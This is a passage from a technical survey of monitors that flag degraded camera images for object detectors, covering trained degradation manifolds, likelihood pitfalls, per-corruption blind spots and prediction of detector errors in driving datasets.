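At severity 1, the first five monitors in the table all do better than chance but miss between 79.9% and 89.0% of degraded images. At severity 5, histograms and Gram matrices score about seven AUROC points higher than nearest neighbours. Both use more than the mean of each channel. This is consistent with the car-edge example, where blur left the mean unchanged. ViM and Mahalanobis have almost identical AUROCs, probably because both put most of their weight on directions in which clean images hardly vary.

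AUROC alone would be a poor basis for choosing among the monitors. At severity 1, Mahalanobis has the lowest AUROC of the first five monitors but misses the fewest degraded images, while histograms have the second-highest AUROC and miss the most. AUROC compares every degraded image with every clean one, whereas the miss rate depends on how many degraded images score higher than 95% of clean ones. A car that can tolerate only a few false alarms needs a threshold in that range.

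According to the paper's text, the flows are below 70% at severity 5, but in its table a single flow reaches 73.6% on the early layers and 73.5% on all layers. These figures don't change the finding that flows are at chance for mild degradation.

### Which layers carry the cues

Degradation directly changes the edges and texture that early layers respond to. The last layers mainly encode what the scene contains, and training tends to make them less sensitive to differences in appearance that don't affect the labels. For the prototype, using six layers instead of only the last raised AUROC at severity 5 from 64.8% to 80.4%. For flows, the early layers alone did as well as all layers together.

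This may also explain why the simple prototype beats the more elaborate Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour monitors from severity 3 on. The prototype includes layers close to the pixels, while the other two monitors start at the 80-by-80 grid. Becker and colleagues did not test the other formulas on the prototype's six layers, so the effect of the formula is unknown.

Work on laser scanners (LiDAR) also favours early layers. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for three-dimensional detectors, summarises earlier findings that early backbone layers are more informative than final ones. It attributes this to the early layers' higher spatial resolution, which suits sparse laser points, so the result does not directly confirm the explanation for blur and noise. For new classes, later layers may work better. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi got their best results by combining the final classification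 layer with the convolutional layers just before it.

### Why a degraded image can look more typical

A likelihood model can rate a degraded image as more typical than a clean one. In the best-known demonstration, which used new content rather than degraded images, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that flows trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. Becker and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for monitoring, where a clean image of an unfamiliar scene can receive a low likelihood while a degraded image receives a comparatively high one because its low-level statistics resemble those of the training data.

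Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose a flow has turned clean images into vectors of 100 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of a clean vector is then about 100, give or take 14. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, although practically no clean image lies near that point. If blur halves every number, the squared length falls to about 25. The log-likelihood includes a term equal to −½ times the squared length, and this term rises from about −50 to −12.5. The blurred image's vector therefore has a density about 10<sup>16</sup> times higher than a typical clean vector's, even though its squared length is far outside the clean range.

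The error rates suggest that something similar happens on COCO. At severity 2, separate flows on the early layers have an AUROC of 50.2%, which is close to chance. However, a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images flags 21.8% of degraded ones, more than four times the 5% expected from random alarms. Each flagged image scores higher than at least 95% of the clean images. For the overall AUROC to be 50.2%, the remaining degraded images can score higher in at most (0.502 − 0.218 × 0.95)/0.782 = 38% of their comparisons with clean images. On average, the unflagged degraded images must therefore look more typical than clean ones. A plausible cause is that some corruptions add unusual responses while others remove normal ones, but the published results do not separate the flows' scores by corruption type.

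One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. In the 100-number example, this would catch the blurred image, because a squared length of 25 is more than five standard deviations below normal. It would work less well where clean scenes vary greatly in detail, since an empty road under a plain sky also produces few strong responses.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same geometric problem, because it too is smallest at the centre. But it stayed above chance on COCO, so geometry cannot be the only reason the flows did badly. The ResNet features may be another reason. Kees and colleagues also found that a flow on ResNet-18 features did not reliably detect any of their simulated faults.

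### A new place or a bad image

A detector's features mainly describe the content of a scene, because that is what training rewards. Distance in feature space therefore responds to unfamiliar content as well as to degradation. If a monitor learned its reference from images of European city streets, sharp pictures of a desert road may lie further from that reference than slightly blurred pictures of the same streets.

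If clean and degraded COCO scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 64% would mean that mild degradation raises the average score by roughly half a standard deviation. If a new location raised the scores of clean images by the same amount, the false alarm rate would increase from 5% to about 13%. A rise of one standard deviation would bring it to 26%. The COCO test cannot reveal this problem because its clean and degraded images show the same scenes.

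It is unclear how large the rise would be in practice. Becker and colleagues tested their own monitor on five other datasets but did not report the generic distances there. Liu and He (2025) provide indirect evidence that the rise could be substantial. They showed that a network can learn to tell with high accuracy which of several large photo collections an image comes from. However, a frozen detector's features may not preserve all the differences between datasets that make this possible.

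A fixed camera, such as one at a road crossing, reduces the difficulty because the background stays the same. An engineer can fit the reference to clean images from that camera, and most remaining differences come from traffic, light and weather. A car that drives to new places has no such reference, and collecting one in each place would require someone to check that the images were clean. An alternative is to train a feature space that responds to degradation but not to the scene.

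Features from larger, general-purpose networks do not clearly solve the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues also fitted ViM to DINO, a vision network that learned from unlabeled images and represents each image with 768 numbers. DINO is useful for describing scenes, but this can be a drawback because the monitor should ignore the scene. The earlier CLIP-IQA result also suggests that general-purpose features may not help, since its features did no better than chance at separating clean from degraded images. DINO also has to run on every image in addition to the detector, and its features contain no information about how that detector responds. As predictors of missed people, both the DINO version and the monitors on YOLOv8 features were barely better than no monitor.

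### Detectors of unknown objects

Sensitivity to content helps when the aim is to find unknown objects. Methods for this task score each box or region separately to detect whether it contains something outside the known classes.

VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis), published by Xuefeng Du and colleagues in 2022, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of the objects in each known class. During training, it draws artificial vectors from the sparse edges of these distributions and teaches the detector to separate them from real objects. SAFE (Sensitivity-Aware Features), published by Samuel Wilson and colleagues in 2023, leaves the detector unchanged. It collects features for each detected box from layers that react strongly to unusual input. A small added network, trained to tell clean images from slightly altered copies, then scores the box.

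Howard, Barrett and Kunze, in *Don't Blindly Trust Your CNN*, apply a similar idea to robots that explore deserts and nuclear sites. Their system divides an image into candidate regions and calculates three novelty scores for each one:

- how badly a network trained on typical regions reconstructs it
- how far its compressed representation lies from its neighbours, adjusted for how crowded they are
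- whether the class confidences form a combination that was usual in training

The distance adjustment matters where a dense cluster borders a sparse one. If *c*(*x*) is the radius around *x* that contains a set number of training points, the adjusted distance is

*d*<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*, *y*) = max{*d*(*x*, *y*), *λ* |*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)|}.

With *λ* = 3, two points that are 1 apart but have radii of 0.5 and 1.3 get an adjusted distance of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The weighted combination of the three scores identified misclassifications and unknown classes with a precision of up to 67%. The desert test set contained only 60 images, 10 of them with novel content, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere.

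Object-level scores can flag a strange animal on the road in a sharp image, but a monitor of imaging conditions should accept that image. VOS and SAFE also need a detected box to score, so, like confidence, they can't be computed when fog removes every detection. The candidate regions of Howard and colleagues don't depend on detections. However, they come from dividing the image by visual similarity, so heavy fog or blur would probably merge an object with its background before any novelty score could assess it.

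## Training a feature space to encode degradation

Training can make a network's features depend on an image's degradation rather than its content. If the training objective rewards the network for placing different scenes with the same blur close together, the network can succeed only by discarding the differences between scenes. Researchers call the resulting feature space a *distortion manifold* or *degradation manifold*. An image's position in it reflects the kind and strength of the image's degradation and, ideally, nothing else. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface inside a larger space, but this literature uses the word loosely.

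The idea comes from image quality assessment. *GraphIQA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2021) represents each type of distortion as a graph. One sub-network learns to tell the types apart, and another learns how images with different strengths of the same distortion are distributed.

### ARNIQA: the same damage on different pictures

*ARNIQA* (Agnolucci, Galteri and colleagues, 2024) trained such a space without human ratings. It uses 24 types of distortion in seven groups: brightness, blur, spatial distortion, noise, colour, compression, and sharpness and contrast. For each training example, it draws one to four types, at most one from each group, and applies them in random order, each at one of five strengths. The order matters because noise added before a blur becomes soft blotches, while noise added afterwards stays sharp. It chooses mild strengths more often because several strong distortions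 together would make most pictures unrecognisable.

The software applies the same chain to two unrelated photographs. Their feature vectors form a *positive pair*. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes apart the vectors of photographs with different chains. Earlier models such as Re-IQA took both halves of a pair from one distorted photograph, so the network could match them partly by content. When Agnolucci and colleagues tried this in their own set-up, the average rank correlation between predicted quality and human ratings on four test sets fell from 0.93 to 0.83. Limiting each chain to a single distortion instead lowered the correlation only to 0.92.

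Random chains often differ so much that they are easy to tell apart. The group therefore added *hard negatives*, which are half-size copies of the same photographs with the same chain applied. A hard negative differs from its original only by the lost resolution, yet training pushes the two apart. Another quality model, CONTRIQUE, treats such half-size copies as equivalent to the originals.

The group froze the network and fitted a linear regression to predict human ratings from its features. One of their tests is relevant to monitoring, where inputs will be damaged in ways the designers did not foresee. They fitted the regression to ratings of pictures with 6 types of distortion and applied it to a collection with 24. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best competing model. The features therefore seem to arrange unfamiliar distortions much as they arrange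 familiar ones.

When Becker and colleagues applied ARNIQA to their mixed-corruption COCO test, its quality score performed poorly, with an AUROC of 52.1% at severity 1 and 60.2% at severity 5. The cosine distance from the average feature vector of clean COCO images did much better, at 73.6% and 85.7%.

The gap may arise because the regression reduces thousands of features to one weighted sum. Suppose blur moves the feature vector 3 units along one axis and noise moves it 3 units along another, and the regression gives these axes weights of 0.8 and 0.1. Blur then changes the quality score by 2.4, but noise changes it by 0.3, which is small enough for ordinary variation between photographs to hide. The feature vector's distance from the clean average can register both shifts.

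Even so, the ARNIQA distance is only about three points ahead of BRISQUE at severity 5 and slightly behind it at severity 1.

### Reading six layers of the detector

Becker and colleagues built their degradation manifold on the detector's own backbone. For YOLOv10, the monitor uses features from six layers. The first has 64 channels on a 320 by 320 grid, and the last has 1,024 channels on a 20 by 20 grid.

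For each layer, a small filter combines the channels within each cell, which reduces every layer to the same number of channels. The monitor then pools each grid into one vector. The plain average used by many feature monitors can dilute a local fault, so the group uses *attention pooling*, which learns how much weight each cell deserves. In its common form, each cell gets a relevance value *r*<sub>*c*</sub> and a weight

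*w*<sub>*c*</sub> = e<sup>*r*<sub>*c*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>*r*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>.

Suppose a channel responds with 0, 0, 0 and 8 in four cells. The average is 2. If the relevance values are 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last cell's weight is 7.39/10.39 = 0.71, and the pooled response is 5.7.

The monitor joins the six vectors end to end and passes the result through a *projection head*, a small network that compresses it into a shorter vector *z*. It then scales *z* to length 1, so only its direction matters.

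### Two accounts of the training pairs

Training follows ARNIQA's method, with chains of random degradations, positive pairs and hard negatives. Becker and colleagues describe the pairs differently in the main text of their paper and in its supplement.

According to the main text, a positive pair consists of two clean images degraded with the same chain. According to the supplement, the two images share the sequence of operations but draw their strengths independently, so one might have light blur and the other heavy blur. Pulling such pairs together trains the network to ignore severity. In ARNIQA, by contrast, the strengths are part of the chain, so both images get the same ones.

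For the hard negatives, the main text describes a central crop "to half spatial resolution", which could mean fewer pixels or a smaller part of the scene. The supplement specifies a crop that covers half the width and half the height, enlarged again to 640 pixels a side. Both accounts place this step after the degradation, whereas ARNIQA shrinks the photograph first. The enlargement makes a blur 5 pixels wide into one 10 pixels wide, and turns each speck of noise into a patch of about 2 by 2 pixels. The crop also removes three-quarters of the picture, although the paper describes the step as largely preserving content. A network could therefore separate some hard negatives by what they show.

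### The loss for a batch of four photographs

The training objective is the *NT-Xent loss*, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. For a vector *z* whose partner in the positive pair is *z*<sup>+</sup>, it is

ℓ = −ln [ e<sup>cos(*z*, *z*⁺)/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>cos(*z*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*τ*</sup> ].

The sum runs over all the other vectors in the batch, including the partner. The loss is small when *z* is much closer in direction to its partner than to the other vectors. The temperature *τ* controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from far ones. *B* chains give 2*B* degraded images and 2*B* rescaled copies, and the batch loss is the mean of ℓ over all 4*B* vectors. The two rescaled copies of a pair are each other's partners and serve as hard negatives for the originals.

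In a small example with *B* = 2 and *τ* = 0.5, one chain blurs a street and a beach, and the other adds noise to a kitchen and a forest. Each picture also has a rescaled copy, so there are eight vectors. To keep the arithmetic short, we let the vectors point in only four directions and compare two ways of arranging them.

| Direction | Arranged by degradation | Arranged by scene |
|---|---|---|
| East | blurred street, blurred beach | blurred street and its rescaled copy |
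| North | rescaled copies of both | blurred beach and its rescaled copy |
| West | noisy kitchen, noisy forest | noisy kitchen and its rescaled copy |
| South | rescaled copies of both | noisy forest and its rescaled copy |

A vector in the same direction contributes e<sup>2</sup> = 7.39 to the sum, one at a right angle contributes 1, and one in the opposite direction contributes e<sup>−2</sup> = 0.14. In either arrangement, the blurred street has one vector in its own direction, four at right angles and two opposite, so the sum is 7.39 + 4 + 0.27 = 11.66.

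The street's partner is the blurred beach. When the vectors are arranged by degradation, the beach's vector points in the same direction as the street's, and the loss is −ln(7.39/11.66) = 0.46. When they are arranged by scene, the two vectors are at a right angle, and the loss is −ln(1/11.66) = 2.46. By symmetry, every other vector has the same loss as the street's, so these are also the losses for the whole batch. Minimising the loss therefore favours the arrangement by degradation, even though nobody labels any image "blurred" or "noisy".

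Becker and colleagues train with six chains at a time, so each vector has one partner and 22 negatives, which is few for this kind of training. ARNIQA used 16 chains, which gave each vector 62 negatives.

### The pristine prototype and the score

The loss arranges images relative to one another but doesn't mark any position as normal. For that, the group keeps a *pristine prototype* *μ*, an average of the vectors of clean training images. Early in training, the space is still disordered, so they begin the average only after half of the 100 passes through the training data. From then on they update it as a moving average,

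*μ* ← *αμ* + (1 − *α*) *m*,

where *m* is the mean of the latest clean vectors and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The monitor score is the cosine distance from the prototype, with the same formula as for the untrained prototype.

For example, let *μ* = (1, 0), *m* = (0.8, 0.4) and *α* = 0.9. The new prototype is 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.8, 0.4) = (0.98, 0.04), which has length 0.981. For an image with *z* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of *z* and the new prototype is 0.588 + 0.032 = 0.62, so the score is 1 − 0.62/0.981 = 0.37. A clean image whose *z* points in the same direction as the prototype scores 0.

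Becker and colleagues simplify the score to 1 − *z* · *μ* because *z* has length 1. The prototype *μ* is an average of such vectors, so its length is usually less than 1, as in the example, where the simpler formula gives 0.38. Once training has fixed the prototype, its length is the same for every image, so the simplification does not change the ranking of images or the AUROC.

The prototype doesn't affect the network's weights during training, so no part of the loss pushes degraded images away from it, or pushes badly degraded images further away than mildly degraded ones. The score works only if clean images end up close together and degraded ones end up elsewhere.

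### How much the training adds

On the mixed-corruption COCO test, the manifold had the highest AUROC of any monitor in the paper. Becker and colleagues trained a separate manifold for each of four detectors. The results below are in per cent.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold on YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 |
| Manifold on YOLOv9 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
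| Manifold on YOLOv11 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Manifold on RT-DETR | 83.9 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| ARNIQA distance | 73.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 85.7 |

At severity 2 and above, the four detectors are within about 1.5 points of each other. The recipe therefore does not depend on one particular backbone, though each new detector needs its own training run.

The manifold leads ARNIQA by 15 points at severity 1, but the comparison favours the manifold. It was trained on COCO photographs at the detector's full input size, while ARNIQA was trained on small crops from a different collection and was not adapted to COCO.

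Removing or replacing parts of the method while keeping the YOLOv10 backbone is a better way to judge it. One such control is a plain classifier that uses the same features and learns only to separate clean from degraded images.

| Version | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer prototype, no training on degraded images | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Clean-or-degraded classifier | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Manifold without hard negatives | 86.0 | 91.5 |
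| Manifold with plain average pooling | 85.5 | 96.3 |
| Full manifold | 88.6 | 97.1 |

At severity 1, the classifier provides about 22 of the 25 points that the full manifold gains over the untrained prototype, so most of the improvement there comes simply from training on degraded examples. The contrastive method adds about 3 points at severity 1 and 7 at severity 5. The 7-point gain is worthwhile because it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from nearly 10% to 3%.

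Most of the manifold's lead over the classifier depends on the rescaled crops used as hard negatives. Without them, it is only about one point better. Attention pooling helps more with mild degradation than with strong degradation, where a plain average is nearly as good. Using only the last backbone layer reduced AUROC at severity 4 from 95.3% to 89.1%, which is consistent with the earlier finding that layers near the pixels contain much of the evidence.

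The classifier gives only a single answer, a practical limitation that AUROC does not measure, whereas the manifold also places different degradations in different regions. When Becker and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the vectors in two dimensions, images at severity 5 formed clusters by degradation type, but at severity 1 the clusters overlapped. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but not the distances between clusters, so the plots support the claim that types are separable but provide little evidence about severity.

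### Other cameras and places

An earlier concern about feature distances was that clean images from a new place would score higher. Becker and colleagues tested their monitor on five other datasets without retraining it. KITTI and FLIR (visible-light images only) show views from cars, DETRAC shows traffic from fixed positions, and VisDrone and UAVDT show views from drones.

At severity 2, the AUROC was 89.2% on VisDrone, 94.7% on UAVDT, 96.4% on KITTI and 97.1% on DETRAC, compared with 89.7% on COCO. At severity 1, the AUROC on FLIR was 82.8%, about six points below COCO. The better results may be due to more uniform clean images. COCO's clean photographs come from many cameras and already vary in sharpness and compression, while a driving dataset often comes from one camera set-up.

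The paper is inconsistent about whether the manifold was trained on these datasets. It describes the transfer test as using a manifold trained only on COCO, but its discussion of one plot includes DETRAC, UAVDT and FLIR in the training data and excludes only KITTI and BDD100K. If the same network produced both sets of results, the KITTI results are better evidence of transfer than those from the other driving and traffic datasets.

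These tests also compare clean KITTI images only with degraded KITTI images. If every KITTI image scored higher than every clean COCO image, the AUROC on KITTI could still be perfect, but a threshold set on COCO would flag all KITTI images, including the clean ones. The group's mixed test checks for this by pooling equal numbers of images from COCO and one other dataset. Half of the pairs of clean and degraded images then come from the same dataset, and the other half have one image from each. If the change of dataset has no effect on scores, the mixed AUROC should be close to the average of the two separate results. The table shows this comparison at severity 2.

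| Dataset pooled with COCO | Dataset alone | Average with COCO | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | 89.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| UAVDT | 94.7 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| KITTI | 96.4 | 93.0 | 92.4 |
| DETRAC | 97.1 | 93.4 | 93.3 |

The two right-hand columns agree to within 0.6 points. If we assume for simplicity that scores follow bell curves of equal width, a shift of one standard deviation between the clean images of the two datasets would have lowered the mixed AUROC by about 2.5 points, so a shift that large is unlikely. A shift of half a standard deviation would have lowered it by only about 0.6 points, which matches the drop on KITTI. A shift of that size could still more than double a false alarm rate of 5%, so an engineer who uses the monitor with a new camera should check the threshold on clean images from that camera.

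### Blind spots by corruption type

Becker and colleagues also tested each corruption type separately, using the 19 corruptions of the standard suite and the 24 image-quality distortions used in training. The table shows some of the results.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard suite* | | | | | |
| Gaussian noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fog | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
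| Snow | 82.9 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Frost | 87.5 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Spatter | 55.0 | 60.6 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Brightness | 54.7 | 76.3 | 89.5 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| Elastic transform | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| *Image-quality set* | | | | | |
| Gaussian blur | 48.2 | 61.6 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Darkening | 48.9 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 98.1 |
| Mean shift | 48.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
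| Linear contrast change | 48.2 | 60.0 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 56.9 |

The good results on fog, snow and frost, which the training did not include, suggest that the manifold covers more than known faults. Synthetic fog is almost perfectly separable even at severity 1, but natural fog, snow and rain were harder to separate.

The monitor stays at chance on darkening up to severity 4, even though the training chains include darkening. This is probably because a slightly darkened photograph resembles an ordinary one taken in weaker light, and the clean COCO images include many of those. The same reasoning applies to brightening and to mean shift, which adds a constant to every pixel. Becker and colleagues found that such intensity and linear contrast changes cause comparatively moderate losses of detector accuracy, so some of the missed images may not need an alarm. A camera's engineers would have to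 test whether its darkening is harmless, because detectors can lose much of their accuracy at night.

Spatter, which simulates drops of water or mud on the lens, is a more worrying gap because the drops can hide a pedestrian. The monitor's AUROC is 55.0% at severity 1 and 60.6% at severity 2, so it would miss most light soiling and does not replace a detector built to locate dirt on the lens.

Gaussian blur at severity 1 gives 99.8% in the standard suite and 48.2% in the image-quality set, because each set defines its own strengths.

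The per-type results are also slightly inconsistent with the mixed test. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, they give 91.5% at severity 1 and 98.8% at severity 5, compared with 88.6% and 97.1% on the mixed images. The two tests probably differed slightly in set-up, but the gap is too small to affect the pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### A high score does not always mean stronger damage

Becker and colleagues describe the score as a monotonic proxy for severity, meaning that it should rise as an image gets worse. To test this, they calculated the mean distance from the prototype at each severity level, then the rank correlation between mean distance and severity. A correlation of 1 means the mean distance rises at every step, and −1 means it falls at every step.

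For 17 of the 24 image-quality distortions, the correlation was 1. For the standard suite, only 5 of 19 corruptions reached 1 (spatter, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and pixelation), and 7 had negative correlations. Gaussian noise, impulse noise and defocus blur all had −0.90. With five severity levels, −0.90 means that the distances fall as severity rises, except for one swap between neighbouring ranks, so stronger Gaussian noise gives a lower score on average.

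The AUROC for Gaussian noise is nevertheless 99.9% at every severity, because images at all five levels lie far outside the clean cluster. If clean images scored between 0 and 0.1, noisy images at severities 1 to 5 could average 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and still be perfectly separable from clean ones. Those scores would work well for a monitor that only decides whether an image is clean, but a monitor that slowed a car in proportion to the score would slow it least in the worst noise.

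This is possible because the loss separates degradations without ordering them by distance from the prototype. Even the mildest noise in the standard suite is strong, so the higher levels may lie beyond most of what the network saw in training. If the two halves of a positive pair differ in degradation strength, as described in the supplement, training would weaken the ordering further. The network still orders most training distortions well, which suggests that it learned a fair amount about severity. Becker and colleagues add that the severity levels do not always progress steadily. This is a reasonable explanation for the elastic transform results but not a good one for the noise results.

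### Why joint training costs accuracy

Becker and colleagues train the monitor separately from the detector. Detection training rewards similar features for a sharp car and a slightly blurred one, since both need the same box, whereas the monitor's contrastive training rewards features that differ between the two images.

A simple calculation shows the conflict. Let *δ* be the difference between the shared features of a sharp image and those of its blurred copy. Suppose the detection loss includes a penalty *δ*² for this difference, and the monitor's loss, with weight *λ*, contributes −2*λδ*. The total is

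*δ*² − 2*λδ*,

which is lowest at *δ* = *λ*. The detection penalty there is *λ*², so any weight above zero makes detection worse. Two networks with separate weights do not have to share one value of *δ*. A real backbone has many channels and could use some of them for degradation alone, so the cost need not be as strict as in this example.

Self-Aware Object Detection tested the conflict between the contrastive and detection losses on a smaller version of COCO and on a subset with only people taller or wider than a minimum size. Training the backbone only on the contrastive loss severely damaged detection. Training it on a weighted sum of the two losses recovered most of the accuracy but left a moderate gap compared with ordinary detector training. The experiments used one fixed weight, so a different balance might work better. The paper's proposed remedies include changing the weights during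 training, freezing part of the backbone, and removing the part of each update that conflicts with the other task.

### Running cost

Adding the monitor to YOLOv10 increased the model's time per image from 4.87 to 5.54 milliseconds. With image loading and the other steps included, the mean rose from 14.82 to 15.47 milliseconds, and throughput fell from 67.5 to 64.7 images per second. The monitor adds much less time than Monte Carlo dropout. The group ran the tests on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card, so the added time would probably be longer on a drone's small computer.

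The reported 4% overhead may not apply to the setup used in the main experiments. There, Becker and colleagues fine-tune the backbone for the monitor, and their joint-training study shows that a backbone trained only on the contrastive loss is no longer fit for detection. Keeping the original detector intact therefore seems to require a second copy of the backbone, and running it on every image would probably add more than 0.67 milliseconds. The timing fits better with a small head that reads feature maps the detector has already computed. An engineer should time the configuration that produced the AUROC results before relying on the 4% figure.

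## Predicting the detector's errors directly

The degradation manifold is learned from artificially degraded images, without any record of the detector's errors, so it can give a high score to a noisy image in which the detector finds every car and a low score to a sharp image in which it misses a pedestrian behind a van. Other monitors learn from the detector's errors. An engineer runs the trained detector on labelled images, compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones and records how well it did on each image. A second network then learns to predict this result from the detector's feature maps, so it needs no labels in operation. Robotics researchers call this approach *introspection*.

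The labelled images should be ones the detector was not trained on. Detectors usually do better on their training images, so those images produce too few failures, and perhaps the wrong kind.

### Predicting mAP for one frame

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) used 60% of the images in a driving dataset to train Faster R-CNN to find cars and people. They ran the detector on another 20%, calculated mAP for each image, and labelled the worst *k* per cent as failures, where *k* depends on the application. The last 20% was the test set.

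Their monitor takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the backbone's last layer, which gives 6,144 numbers for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 channels. A small network turns these into a probability of failure. The table compares the monitor's AUROC (in per cent, with failures as the positives) with that of the mean confidence of the boxes that score above 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Monitor, ResNet-18 | Monitor, ResNet-50 | Confidence, ResNet-18 | Confidence, ResNet-50 |
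|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 90.2 | 84.6 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 82.0 | 79.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 85.6 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 71.0 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 69.6 | 58.7 | 50.7 | 56.6 |

The monitor beats mean confidence in every setting, but only by two points with a ResNet-50 detector trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI. Rahman and colleagues point out that it still caught 81.4% of the failures in that setting. They don't give the false alarm rate, but the AUROC of 0.587 implies that it was at least 28%, because a curve that reaches 81.4% at a false alarm rate *f* encloses an area of at least 0.814 × (1 − *f*).

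Another warning sign tested was the number of confident boxes, on the assumption that crowded scenes are harder. On KITTI with ResNet-50, its AUROC was 11.0%, far below chance. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this to 89.0%, which is higher than the trained monitor's 84.6%. On BDD100K the reversed count reaches only about 63%, so it can't replace the trained monitor in general, but the KITTI result shows that a very simple rule can outperform a trained monitor on a single dataset.

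### Predicting mAP over ten frames

The mAP of a single frame is unstable. Suppose a frame shows one pedestrian and five cars, and the detector finds them all. If it misses the pedestrian in the next frame, average precision for people falls from 1 to 0 and mAP from 1 to 0.5. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicts mAP over a sliding window of ten frames.

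Their second monitor averages each backbone layer over its channels, which leaves one map per layer and frame. Global average pooling instead averages over position and keeps the channels. For each layer, the monitor stacks the maps from the ten frames. It then uses a learned filter to shrink the first layer's stack to the size of the second's, joins the two, and repeats this at each later layer. It outputs one of five ordered classes, each covering an mAP range of 0.2. An mAP below 0.4 counts as a failure.

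The experiment used a different dataset at each stage. For example, the detector trained on KITTI, the monitor learned from the detector's errors on BDD100K video, and the test used Waymo video. With Faster R-CNN, the monitor flagged 88% to 92% of bad windows at a 5% false alarm rate. A classifier that used only the last layer flagged 27% to 51%.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one setting, the monitor catches 95% of bad windows at a false alarm rate of 6.4%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.936 × 0.95 = 88.9%. But the reported AUROC is 87.3%, and two of the other three settings have similar discrepancies. These discrepancies are probably too small to explain the monitor's lead over the last-layer classifier, whose AUROC was at most 64.4%.

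The monitor took 3.34 milliseconds per run, compared with 28.11 for the detector. At ten frames per second, a ten-frame window covers a full second, and if the detector misses a pedestrian in three of those frames, the result may hardly change.

### Predicting missed objects

Low mAP is also a poor label when a single missed person matters. If a detector finds nine of ten pedestrians and every car, with no false boxes, the average precisions for the two classes are 0.9 and 1, so the mAP is 0.95 and the frame counts as a success. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, avoid this by labelling a frame as an error if any object lacks a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5.

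Keser and Knoll used this label to compare their method with two from Hakan Yekta Yatbaz and colleagues, who have published a series of monitors for automated driving. One trains a classifier on the feature maps of the backbone's last layer. The other does the same after setting the weaker responses in those maps to zero. Keser and Knoll's method averages each channel in all four stages of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each stage. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

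| Monitor | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on confidence scores | 85.4 | 73.5 | 79.8 | 70.1 |
| Last layer | 89.1 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 69.7 |
| Last layer, weak responses removed | 88.7 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| Four stages, learned weights | 91.2 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |

On BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, a classifier that uses only the confidence scores does slightly better than the two last-layer methods and trails the four-stage method by less than two points.

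A higher AUROC also did not always mean fewer missed errors. For DETR on KITTI, the four-stage method missed 21% of the error frames at its operating threshold, while the last-layer methods missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the small number of error frames, which favours the single-layer methods at that threshold.

The learned weights gave almost no importance to the first backbone stage, whereas layers near the pixels contained much of the evidence in the degradation results. The results probably differ because many misses in ordinary driving images come from small or partly hidden objects rather than from a slight loss of image quality.

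Yatbaz's group has since applied the idea to sequences of laser scans. *TRIM* predicts whether a three-dimensional detector has missed any road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. It condenses each channel to five statistics and uses four scans at a time. Using four scans instead of one raised AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. To catch 95% of the scans with a miss, it would have to flag 76% of the scans without one. Misses occur in about 15% of the test scans, so it would flag 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.76 = 79% of all scans, and fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

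In the same tests, a monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score had an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than chance. The paper's explanation is that scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest score.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

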